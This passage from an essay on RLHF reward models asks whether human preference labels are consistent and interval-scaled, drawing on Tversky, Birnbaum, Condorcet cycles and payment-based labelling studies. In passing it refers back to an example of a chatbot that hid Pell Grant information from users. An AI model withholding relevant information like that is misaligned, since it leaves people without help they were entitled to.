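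There is some evidence that people discover stable preferences through experience. Slovic reports that two teams of economists finally eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recalls that when he and his colleagues tested this hypothesis, departures from standard theory often persisted, even after repeated experience with real incentives. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, call the evidence mixed.

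Even stable choices would not show that a preference existed before the question was asked. People who lose money whenever they are inconsistent have a reason to become consistent, whether or not they had a preference to discover. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) shows that stable choices can also fail to match a person's tastes. In its model, people learn their tastes only by trying things, and trying something new means giving up a familiar option. Someone who wrongly expects to dislike an expensive food may therefore never try it and learn that they were mistaken.

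Labellers are in a poor position to discover their preferences because they don't send the email and never learn whether the professor granted the extension. The feedback they get tends to come from researchers, as it did in Ouyang and colleagues' chat room. Labellers who become more consistent after such feedback may have learned the researchers' standard instead of their own.

Showing people their conflicting answers and asking which one they stand by may be a more direct way to tell discovery from construction. Sugden published emails in which Kahneman describes trying this informally. He asked people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing the original, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. Those who first said they wouldn't replace the lost ticket often changed their minds after considering the lost cash, but people who heard the questions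 in the opposite order kept their first answer. This suggests that they regarded one answer as better. But when people saw that they had contradicted themselves in choosing between medical programmes described in terms of lives saved or lives lost, they were "dumbfounded", and neither answer seemed truer to them.

People may have a preference before they are asked in some cases but not in others. Developers could check this by showing labellers pairs on which they had contradicted themselves. If labellers consistently endorsed one of their answers, whichever version of the comparison they saw first, it would be reasonable to call the other answer a mistake.

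### What the three views predict

The construction view would be as hard to refute as strict operationalism if its defenders counted every changed answer as evidence for it. To be testable, it has to predict which answers will change and in which direction. If the view is right, labels should be stable when one response is clearly better. When there are good reasons to prefer either one, labels should move towards the response that is better on the feature the question or comparison draws attention to.

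| | Labels are noisy readings | Labels define the target | The question creates the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent order | One order, with random cycles mostly among close responses | Any pattern, including cycles | Systematic cycles when different pairs bring different features to mind |
| Type of scale | The same edit changes a response's score equally against every rival | Scores depend on the mix of pairs unless the product rule holds | Gaps depend on the wording, the time allowed and the rival response |
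| Repetition | People switch mostly between close responses, and equivalent wordings agree | Individuals may switch, but the overall vote is stable under one procedure | Answers shift in predictable directions with wording and context |
| Agreement between people | High when one response is clearly better | Any level | Higher when people share instructions and context |
| Attribute tracked | The one the question names | Whatever decides the vote | Whatever stands out in the comparison |

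## Whether comparisons form a consistent order

If people prefer answer A to B and B to C, a reward model has to score A above C, but people may still prefer C to A. Psychologists have argued for more than 50 years about whether preferences really form cycles like this. Almost all their evidence comes from choices between gambles. An experimenter can change a gamble's odds and prize in small steps and ask about the same pair many times.

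### Tversky's gambles

Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) starts with a rule that seems sensible but leads to cyclic preferences. An employer cares far more about intelligence than experience, but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. If two candidates' scores differ by three points or less, the employer ignores the difference and hires the more experienced one. Three candidates have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and six, four and two years of experience, respectively. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of their experience, but prefers the third to the first because their scores differ by four points.

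A labeller could do the same with three answers to a medical question that contain one, two and three small errors, where the answers with more errors are easier to read. The labeller might treat one extra error as negligible and choose the more readable answer when comparing one error with two, or two with three, but still choose the one-error answer over the three-error answer. No set of scores can reproduce all three choices.

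To see whether people behave like this, Tversky used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the odds only as the black part of a disc, so the odds of neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart. Tversky expected some people to pick the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles and the better odds when comparing distant ones.

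Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose choices leaned this way. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction he expected, and five of these violations were statistically significant by his test. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

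The students did not notice that their choices were intransitive. One accurately described choosing by the prize when the odds of two gambles were close and by the odds when they were far apart. When asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, the student answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

Tversky's second experiment was a little closer to judging text. He asked 36 students to choose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. He kept 15 of the students and gave them new applicants, with differences set to suit the threshold he inferred from their earlier choices. About 31% of their triples were intransitive, compared with the 20% he would have expected from noisy choices that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. One student, shown his own cycles, said he must have made a mistake. When Tversky explained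 the rule, the student called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

These experiments show that cycles can happen, but not how common they are, because Tversky chose both the people and the options to produce them. Of 36 new students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only six did when he made the differences in odds larger.

Tversky also had a more general explanation that doesn't assume people ignore small differences. People can judge each option as a whole and then compare the totals, which always gives a consistent order. Or they can compare the options feature by feature and add up the advantages. He proved that with three or more features, this second method guarantees a consistent order only if each advantage counts in exact proportion to its size. If a large difference in accuracy counts for more than the sum of the small differences that make it up, some options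 will form a cycle. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) still compares accounts in which one feature can compensate for another with accounts in which it can't.

Tversky thought people were more likely to judge options as wholes when they saw them one at a time, and to compare features when the display showed one feature at a time. Preference labelling falls somewhere in between, because labellers see both responses together but have to pick out the features themselves.

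### A changeable person can look inconsistent

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), object that Tversky's measure does not distinguish cyclic preferences from preferences that change over time. In their example, a professor lets a student choose two possible meeting places and then picks whichever is closer to where she has just taught. On Mondays her order is the alumni centre, the library, the coffee shop. On Wednesdays it is the library, the coffee shop, the alumni centre, and on Fridays the coffee shop, the alumni centre, the library. Over a term she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity even though her order is consistent on each day.

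Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a different hypothesis, that a person always has some consistent order but may have a different one each time they choose. Any order of A, B and C makes one or two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" true, so the probabilities of the three statements must add up to between 1 and 2. The professor's add up to exactly 2, so her choices fit the hypothesis. If someone picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 30% of the time, the total is 2.1, so their choices don't fit it, even though they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

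This condition is called the triangle inequality, and votes can satisfy it while badly breaking the Bradley–Terry model's product rule. The earlier votes of 80% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 75% for A over C are an example. The shares for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.25 = 1.75, so a population of people with consistent rankings could have produced these votes.

By this test, only one of Tversky's eight students had a significant violation. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne pointed out a separate flaw in his original test. The usual formula for significance doesn't work when the best-fitting transitive model has probabilities of exactly one half, which is the boundary of what transitivity allows. With the right formula, only one student significantly violated even weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues found that researchers had cited this correction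 fewer than 25 times in 20 years, but had cited Tversky more than 600 times.

They then reanalysed data from more than 20 other studies. In 107 sets of choices pooled across people, only four violations were significant, about as many as chance would produce. They also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students they had not screened, raising the prizes in line with inflation and adding two new sets of gambles. Each student made 818 choices. Two of the 54 tests gave a significant violation, both from the same student. The worst result in the literature they reviewed came from a study of birds, where four of 12 had significant violations.

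This is good evidence that Tversky's cycles are much rarer than citations of his work suggest. It is weaker evidence that people have consistent preferences, because the hypothesis allows a person's order of preference to change completely from one choice to the next. Someone whose order changed this way while comparing emails to a professor would pass the test, but a developer could hardly say that person's labels measured one fixed quantity.

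### Separating errors from changes of mind

Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, argues that the triangle inequality can reject transitive preferences and accept intransitive ones. Suppose someone always prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, but clicks the wrong option 10% of the time on A against B and on B against C, and 30% of the time on A against C. The probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A add up to 2.1, which is above the inequality's limit of 2, so this person fails despite having transitive preferences. Now suppose someone has a cyclic preference a third of the time, the opposite cycle another third, and the order A, B, C the rest of the time. The same three probabilities are two-thirds, two-thirds and one-third, which add up to less than 2, so this person passes despite having cyclic preferences two-thirds of the time.

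Percentages for separate pairs don't show which choices a person made together. Birnbaum keeps this information by asking every question twice in a session. He assumes that true preferences stay fixed within a session, so if a person answers the same question differently, one answer must be an error. If people contradict themselves 18% of the time on a pair, their error rate for that pair is 10%, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Three options allow six consistent orders and two cycles. With the error rates, Birnbaum can estimate how often each of these eight patterns was the person's true preference.

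In the experiment, 22 people answered each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. The gambles came from an earlier study by Butler and Pogrebna and invite cycles in a different way from Tversky's. In one set, each gamble has three equally likely prizes, in pounds:

- A pays 15, 15 or 3.
- B pays 10 whatever happens.
- C pays 27, 5 or 5.

Gamble A pays more than gamble B two times out of three, B pays more than gamble C two times out of three, and C pays more than A five times out of nine. Anyone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

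Most people's answers were consistent with transitivity, but seven of the 22 people showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Fourteen showed evidence that their true preferences had changed during the study. For 21 of the 22, answers tended to differ more when the sessions were further apart. This is a problem for the statistical tests used by Regenwetter and colleagues, which assume that each choice is independent of the others.

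Birnbaum's own assumption, that preferences stay fixed within a session, would be harder to defend for preference labels. If one comparison draws a labeller's attention to brevity and the labeller then judges the next pair differently, the preference has changed, but the method will count the change as an error. Birnbaum reports simulations in which the test still correctly identified cyclic preferences when this assumption was false, so the problem may affect the estimated error rates more than the conclusion about transitivity.

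### What hesitation reveals

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) use response times to separate preference from noise. People usually decide faster when they see a bigger difference between two options. Someone who picks A slowly in 60% of trials and B immediately in the other 40% may therefore like B more on average. The researchers infer a preference for A only if, for every possible time limit, the person picks A within that limit at least as often as B.

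This helps with the professor who meets her student at the nearest place. On two days out of three, she ranks the alumni centre one position above the library, and on the third she ranks it two positions below. If she decides faster when the gap is two positions than when it is one, her fastest choices will all favour the library. The method will then not infer a preference for the alumni centre from her slower choices, even though they are the majority, so it will find no cycle.

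Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments designed to study cycles, with 60 and 30 participants. They examined loops of gambles, such as a against b, b against c and c against a, and kept only those where the method identified every preference. On average, 19% of a person's loops were genuine cycles in the larger experiment and 14% in the smaller one.

In the most common cycles, people repeatedly accepted a little less money for slightly better odds, then accepted much worse odds for a lot more money, which took them back to where they started. Tversky's students cycled in the opposite direction, repeatedly accepting slightly worse odds for a little more money, then accepting a lot less money for much better odds. Both groups treated a large difference differently from the small ones that made it up.

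A later version of *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) adds a simpler check. If noise caused most violations of weak stochastic transitivity, the violations should usually include a slow, difficult choice. But 54% of the violations in the larger experiment and 90% in the smaller one involved only pairs that the person decided faster than their own median response time.

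The researchers overstate their result when they conclude that no model combining noise with transitive preferences can explain these cycles. Their theorem is about exact distributions of response times, which they had to estimate from at most a few dozen choices per pair. It also assumes that people choose faster when their preference is stronger, but someone who picks the larger prize whenever the odds look similar may decide quickly without caring much which gamble they get.

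Still, together with Birnbaum's seven participants, these results make it hard to dismiss every cycle as an error. Most people nevertheless had a consistent order most of the time, even for gambles that researchers chose because they invite cycles. Loomes and Pogrebna found a similar pattern in repeated choices between bets and sums of money. This consistency fits the view that labels are noisy measurements of a real quantity better than it fits a strong version of the view that questions create preferences. But the remaining cycles seem to depend on which features a comparison makes important, as the construction view predicts.

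### Why one cycle proves little

Asking each question once cannot reliably distinguish a cyclic preference from a mistake. Suppose people with a consistent order compare three options in pairs and answer one question in 10 wrong. They will produce a cycle 9% of the time. If one person in 20 truly has a cyclic preference and makes errors at the same rate, about 70% of the observed cycles will still come from people with a consistent order.

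Counting cycles is also a poor way to measure how inconsistent someone is. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a person who ranks 102 objects perfectly except for one reversed pair. If the two objects are two places apart in the ranking, the reversal creates one cycle. If they are at opposite ends, it creates 100, because each object in between forms a cycle with the reversed pair. A dataset with many cycles could therefore contain only a few reversed pairs.

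The same problem appeared in their experiment. The student with the two significant violations had 29 intransitive triples in one set of gambles and 46 in another. In 12 other cases, a student had more than 29 intransitive triples without significantly violating the model of changing but consistent orders.

### Consistent people can form an inconsistent group

Preference datasets usually combine choices from many people, and a group can have cyclic preferences even if all its members are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Suppose three labellers rank three responses as follows:

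| Labeller's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A, 2/3 | B, 2/3 | C, 2/3 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of two-thirds. This is the same pattern as the professor's, with three people instead of three days of the week.

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are equal for all three responses, because each one wins three of its six comparisons. The model therefore predicts a 50% vote for every pair, when the actual split is 67% to 33%. It would give the same scores if the labellers had tossed coins. Equal scores are fair in one respect, because no response has a better claim to come first. But a developer looking at the scores would conclude that people had no preferences, when every labeller had a complete ranking.

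In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, if no pair is tied, a reward model can give the higher score to the majority's preferred response in every pair exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. This result concerns only which score is higher, so a more flexible formula for turning scores into votes would not help when there is a cycle. Without ties or cycles, majority preferences are transitive, as an ordinal scale requires.

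Liu and colleagues also show that checking triples is enough to detect any cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one. By the same reasoning, any longer cycle also implies a cycle of three.

### How likely are majority cycles?

Three responses can be ranked in six ways. Liu and colleagues estimate that if every way of dividing a population among those rankings is equally likely, about 6% of the divisions produce a majority cycle. With more responses, more triples could form a cycle. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They conclude from this that reward models will almost certainly fail to represent human preferences.

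The chance of a cycle depends heavily on the assumptions about how labellers rank responses. In the simplest version, each labeller has a strict ranking chosen completely at random. The population is then evenly split on every pair, and any cycle is due to which labellers the developer happened to hire. Three such labellers judging three responses produce a cycle one time in 18.

The more realistic version gives each response a positive weight and makes labellers more likely to rank heavier responses higher. In this model, the chance that a labeller ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Majority preferences across the whole population therefore have no cycles. Cycles appear in the proof because the number of labellers stays fixed while the number of responses grows, and many of those responses have nearly equal weights. The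 proof is a good reason not to trust majority votes from small panels, but it doesn't show that cycles would be a problem for a reward model trained on enough people.

A cycle can also be harmless. In another example from Liu and colleagues, A beats B with 51% of the vote, B beats C with 51%, and C beats A with 54%, but a fourth response, D, beats all three with between 51% and 53%. Because of the cycle, no reward model can match every majority. But if each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model still scores D highest, and a chatbot that always gave D would give the response that beats every alternative.

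Liu and colleagues prove that such an overall winner also becomes unlikely as responses are added. With three labellers, its probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses. The proof uses the same models, so it too may apply more to small panels than to people at large. Nash learning avoids the problem of fitting scores to a cycle, but how useful this is depends on whether real votes form large cycles.

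### Most preference datasets cannot answer the question

Testing whether a labeller is consistent requires that person's separate choices on all three pairs in a triple, while testing for majority cycles requires many votes on each pair. Most preference datasets store isolated pairs, so they allow neither test. HelpSteer3, for example, has several people judge the same pair, which is useful for measuring agreement but not transitivity. Rankings like those of Ouyang and colleagues can't contain cycles, because each one puts the responses in a single order.

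A larger dataset does not solve the problem. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. Nearly all of them must come from SHP-2, by far the largest of the three datasets it combines, which draws on discussion sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange. SHP-2 infers preferences from comment scores, not from records of people comparing two answers. It counts one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later but still has a higher score.

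Labels made this way cannot form a cycle, however inconsistent the people voting on the comments were. If A is later than B and scored higher, and B is later than C and scored higher, then A is also later than C and scored higher. The other two sources contain direct judgments between pairs of answers, but Jahan and colleagues test only AI judges for transitivity, not these judgments.

Some researchers have built datasets of cyclic preferences to test whether new training methods can handle them. They often start with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI model rated responses on criteria such as truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They create a cycle by switching criterion between pairs, so response A might beat B on truthfulness, B beat C on honesty, and C beat A on helpfulness.

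A dataset that uses a different criterion for each pair in a cycle is a reasonable test of whether a method can represent cycles, but it is not evidence that people's preferences are cyclic. The labels rank A over B, B over C and C over A only because the criterion changes from pair to pair. Each criterion on its own gives a consistent order.

### Cycles in AI judges

AI judges are much easier to test because a researcher can cheaply ask them about every pair. Jahan and colleagues found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, all now old models. They listed the comparisons in each triple as A with B, B with C, and C with A, and treated the triple as untestable when B won the first two, because the third comparison could not complete a cycle. Their rates therefore can't be compared directly with the 5–9% that *Voting with the Graph* reported for AI judges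 in 2025.

The order in which answers are shown may explain some of these cycles. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the two answers, accuracy fell by about two percentage points for Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5 but barely changed for GPT-4o, which also had the fewest cycles. A judge that always picked the first answer would produce a cycle every time if shown A then B, B then C, and C then A. People may have a similar bias, but tests on language models can't establish how large it is or how often it causes cycles.

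### How to test labellers directly

A direct test on people need not require many comparisons. In the group version of Birnbaum's method, everyone answers each question at least twice in a single session. For three emails to the professor, comparing each pair twice would take six comparisons per labeller, mixed in with other work and with the emails in varying positions. With 500 labellers, the test would take 3,000 comparisons, compared with more than 40,000 in HelpSteer3.

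The main difficulty would be memory. People easily forget whether they have seen a gamble with an 8/24 or a 9/24 chance of winning, but they will probably recognise an email they read 10 minutes ago. If they repeat their earlier answer from memory, the estimated error rate will be too low, and some accidental cycles will look genuine. A longer gap between repeats would help but would also give people more time to change their minds.

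The choice of responses would matter as much as the number of labellers. Triples modelled on Tversky's gambles, which trade small losses in accuracy for small gains in readability, would test whether labellers can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Measuring how often this happens in practice would require ordinary triples from real training data.

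## Whether the scores carry more than an order

The gaps between a reward model's scores may mean nothing, even if labellers' choices put the responses to every prompt in a consistent order. Standard RLHF and some other uses of the scores depend on these gaps, while others use only the order.

### What different uses require

Best-of-n sampling demands the least of the scores because it uses only their order. A chatbot writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If the scores of three emails to the professor change from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 10, the user still gets the same email. *InfAlign* (2024) places best-of-n among the procedures that depend only on a response's calibrated reward, which is the share of the model's own responses that it outscores. Changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect this share.

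Maximising average reward requires more than an order. Suppose one chatbot always writes the middle email and another tosses a coin between the best and the worst. If the emails score 0, 1 and 2, both chatbots average 1. If the best email scores 10 instead, the coin-tossing chatbot averages 5 and wins. If the best email scores 1.1, the coin-tossing chatbot averages 0.55 and loses. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues describe a more serious case in *ResponseRank* (2025), where an AI system must choose between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre. Knowing the order of the three outcomes isn't enough to make that choice.

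*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) notes that without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy is typically deterministic, meaning it always gives the same response to a given prompt. RLHF includes this penalty, and the best model then gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β), where π₀ is the starting model's probability for that response, r is its score and β is the strength of the penalty. Every response the starting model could write keeps some probability, and the gaps between scores determine how far training shifts the odds between responses.

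Suppose the original model writes the worst, middle and best emails a third of the time each:

| Scores | β | Probabilities after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 9%, 24%, 67% |
| 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 9%, 24%, 67% |
| 0, 2, 4 | 2 | 9%, 24%, 67% |
| 0, 1, 1.1 | 1 | 15%, 40%, 45% |
| 0, 1, 10 | 1 | almost 0%, almost 0%, almost 100% |

In the second row, adding 5 to every score multiplies all three weights by the same factor, which cancels out when the weights are converted to probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt never changes the best policy. In the third row, the scores double, and doubling β offsets this. The last two rows keep the order but change the relative sizes of the gaps, and no choice of β can restore them.

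*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the penalised policy by drawing 8,192 responses to each prompt and weighting every response by the exponential of its score. Best-of-n, by contrast, would look only for the highest score among its samples.

RLHF therefore needs an interval scale within each prompt. It also needs the same unit across prompts, because β is the same for all of them. If a good response beats a bad one by 1 point and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of the good one over the bad one by 2.7. Doubling the scores for medical prompts alone would raise that factor to 7.4 for those prompts, and the chatbot would change more on medicine than on emails.

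| Use | What the scores must get right |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of n responses | Order within a prompt |
| Training with a penalty for moving away from π₀ | Relative gaps within a prompt, and one unit across prompts |
| Adding the scores of two reward models | The above, plus a sensible exchange rate between the two units |
| Comparing two chatbots' average scores on the same prompts | Relative gaps, and one unit across prompts |
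| Comparing their average scores on different prompts | The above, plus a common zero |

### Trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm can always find the best model from labels that record only which response in each pair is preferred. Suppose one chatbot gives a better medical answer, another writes a better email, and they are otherwise identical. A developer who cares more about the medical answer prefers the first chatbot, and one who cares more about the email prefers the second. Both developers would label every pair of responses the same way, so an algorithm that uses only the labels must choose the same chatbot for both, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

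This result applies even if one person supplies all the labels, unlike the earlier result about average utility, illustrated by the chatbot that hid the Pell Grant, which concerned differences between people.

Whitfill and Slocum assume that the developer's preferences over whole models are complete, transitive and continuous. They also assume independence, which means that mixing two models with the same share of a third does not change which the developer prefers. These assumptions imply that the developer ranks models by the sum of their scores over all prompts. The scores are fixed except for the choice of one shared unit and a separate constant for each prompt. RLHF allows the same freedom, so these scores would provide exactly the information that training requires.

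The theorem's standard is high, because the algorithm must succeed for every possible preference and every possible set of models. If a third chatbot combined the good medical answer with the good email, both developers would want it, and the order of the responses would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum do have some evidence that training involves trade-offs in practice. When they trained a model with DPO, the average loss on 100 held-out comparisons fell, but the loss on 27 of them had risen by the end of training. Some of these increases may come from poor generalisation, which better training could fix, rather than from a conflict between prompts.

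The theorem also assumes that each label exactly matches what the developer prefers. Real labels are noisy, and the Bradley–Terry model uses that noise to estimate how far apart the scores are.

### Whether noise reveals strength

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which features of a reward function different kinds of data can reveal, including comparisons between sequences of actions, such as a robot's movements. Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones if people make mistakes in the way the Bradley–Terry formula describes. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

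The form of the noise is the more basic problem. Whitfill and Slocum compare a response containing an obvious spelling mistake with one containing dangerous medical advice. Each would lose almost every time to a corrected version of itself. If both lose 98% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives both pairs a score gap of 3.9. A frequency close to 100% shows that nearly everyone can see which response is better, but it doesn't show that the difference is important.

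Labellers could show that the medical error is worse by comparing a misspelt safe answer with a well-spelt dangerous one. Suppose the safe answer wins this comparison 98% of the time too. If the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores put the misspelt answer 3.2 points and the dangerous answer 6.4 points below the clean one. The order is now right, but the second gap is twice the first because of the votes and the formula, not because the dangerous advice is twice as bad as a spelling mistake. If the spelling mistake is in an email and the dangerous advice is in an answer to a different prompt, labellers never compare them directly.

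*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) shows how this affects training. Suppose one response beats a good reference response 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. People would probably consider the two about equally good. Yet their Bradley–Terry scores differ by 2.3, so with β set to 1, training raises the odds of the second response relative to the first by a factor of 10. Wang and colleagues conclude that Bradley–Terry rewards "don't automatically correspond to utilities".

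They propose using the logarithm of a response's probability of beating the reference response as its reward. The move from 99% to 99.9% then raises the odds by only about 1%. Without a reference, any curved transformation would depend on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. The reference was a stock refusal for harmlessness and, for helpfulness, a score that only 15% of the original model's responses would exceed.

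The same transformation matters when developers add scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both, and another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores add up to the same total, although the second response is mediocre at helping. With transformed scores, training favours the first by a factor of 1.8. AI judges rated chatbots trained this way substantially better than those trained on raw scores. But the new spacing between scores comes from the researchers' decision to count a response as good if it beats a chosen reference, not from the labels.

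### Using choice probabilities directly

A developer can avoid the question by making choice probability the goal. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) note that the usual objective gives small improvements near 100% the same reward as much larger ones near 50%. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts the same as a rise from 99% to about 99.3%. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation, maximises the average probability that people prefer the model's response to one from a fixed source. A rise from 50% to 60% then counts the same as a rise from 89% to 99%.

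Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that only a form of win rate can evaluate a model while respecting both the preferences in the data and how common each prompt and response is. This is a reason to choose win rate as the target. It suits the view that labels define the target, since win rate needs no assumption about how the frequency of a preference relates to its strength. But win rate doesn't help a developer who wants serious errors to count for more, because correcting a spelling mistake and removing dangerous advice can raise it by the same amount.

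### When each pair has one label

Choice probabilities are hard to observe when most pairs have only one label. A single label looks like a 100–0 vote, and the Bradley–Terry score gap that best fits it is infinite. A few extra labels don't help much. If people prefer A to B 80% of the time, three labellers will still all pick A 51% of the time.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that an infinite gap also makes the penalty in RLHF ineffective, so the best policy would never write the losing response, however large β is. They argue that DPO is vulnerable to this, while standard RLHF avoids it in practice because the reward model does not fit the labels perfectly. The size of a gap therefore depends partly on how closely the developer lets the reward model fit the labels.

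The network can still learn finite gaps from single labels because it treats similar pairs alike. Suppose it sees 100 pairs of emails, each labelled once, that differ mainly in that one email apologises. If labellers prefer the apologetic email in 73 pairs, the network can lower its loss by scoring apologetic emails about 1 point higher, the same gap that would fit a 73 to 27 split of 100 votes on a single pair. It can then apply that gap to an email no labeller has seen.

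Kaufmann and colleagues point out that standard RLHF relies entirely on this kind of generalisation to learn how strong a preference is. Generalisation solves the shortage of labels for each pair, but the network still estimates a frequency. If spelling mistakes lose 98% of the time and dangerous advice loses only 60% of the time because labellers often miss it, a network with unlimited data will learn score gaps of 3.9 and 0.4, and will penalise the spelling mistakes almost 10 times as heavily as the dangerous advice.

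### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labellers how strongly they prefer one response to another. Their labellers picked the better of two responses and then stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 of these judgements on pairs from Anthropic's dataset and from public votes on Chatbot Arena. Labellers reported that each judgement took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary label. The reward model then learns scores by minimising the squared error between their differences and the stated amounts.

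The payments look sensible in the examples shown. In a pair with a value of 6.34, one response explained common data structures and the other was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a pair with a value of 0.13, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, and one was slightly more formal.

When Whitfill and Slocum plotted all the payments, the distribution had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. The Bradley–Terry model implies a logistic distribution for the variation around each pair's true difference, but it doesn't specify how those true differences are spread across thousands of pairs. The pooled payments could therefore have many shapes even if the model were exactly right for every pair, so Whitfill and Slocum are too quick to present this result as evidence against it.

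They also trained one model on the payments and another on the choices alone, then tested both on held-out payments. The model trained on payments had 55.92% lower squared error. This shows that the payments contain a pattern a model can learn and that Bradley–Terry scores capture much less of it. But we would expect a model trained on payments to predict them better, so the result can't show that payments measure importance.

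A third experiment is more informative because it has an independent check. Labellers judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, and also said which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the model the labeller preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. If a labeller prefers two small improvements to one large one exactly when the small payments add up to more, the payments can be treated as quantities. But the labellers may have remembered their payments and added them up, which would make the agreement weaker evidence.

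With real training data, the two methods picked the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% of the time for payments and 51.1% for choices. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each pair by its payment, the gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8%. Using payments also improved results on differences that an AI judge considered substantive, but worsened them on differences of style. Training on payments seems to have favoured the pairs labellers valued most, as intended.

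### Is a stated payment an interval measure?

Whitfill and Slocum argue that money has a natural scale, because $5 is worth five times as much as $1. This holds only if each extra dollar is worth the same to the labeller, which they assume. The assumption is reasonable when the sums are small, but less so when labellers are valuing a medical error that could kill someone, because their budget may limit the amount they name.

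Dollars are also worth different amounts to different people. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's payments by their standard deviation to put everyone on a common scale. This removes the effect of wealth, but also any real difference in how much people care. After the division, a labeller who thinks most answers are equally good has the same spread as one who sees large differences everywhere.

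Labellers did not actually pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which real and hypothetical payments did not differ greatly, but participants in such studies are usually valuing something they might receive. A labeller judging answers to a stranger's medical question has no use for the answer. Some labellers gave values relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in dollars, and the final dataset combines both kinds of value. In a small check, labellers agreed with one another about 67% of the time.

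Preference reversals give another reason for caution. Payments for better answers could be biased in the same way as the prices people set for long shots. People might start from an answer's length, which is easy to notice, as they started from the prize when pricing long shots.

Additivity is a direct test. If a labeller would pay $2 to replace the rude email with the terse one and $3 to replace the terse one with the polite one, they should pay $5 to replace the rude one with the polite one. This is close to the test that listeners failed when they doubled and then tripled a loudness. Whitfill and Slocum do not include additivity in their three checks on the quality of the payments, and their training method imposes it by fitting payments to differences between scores.

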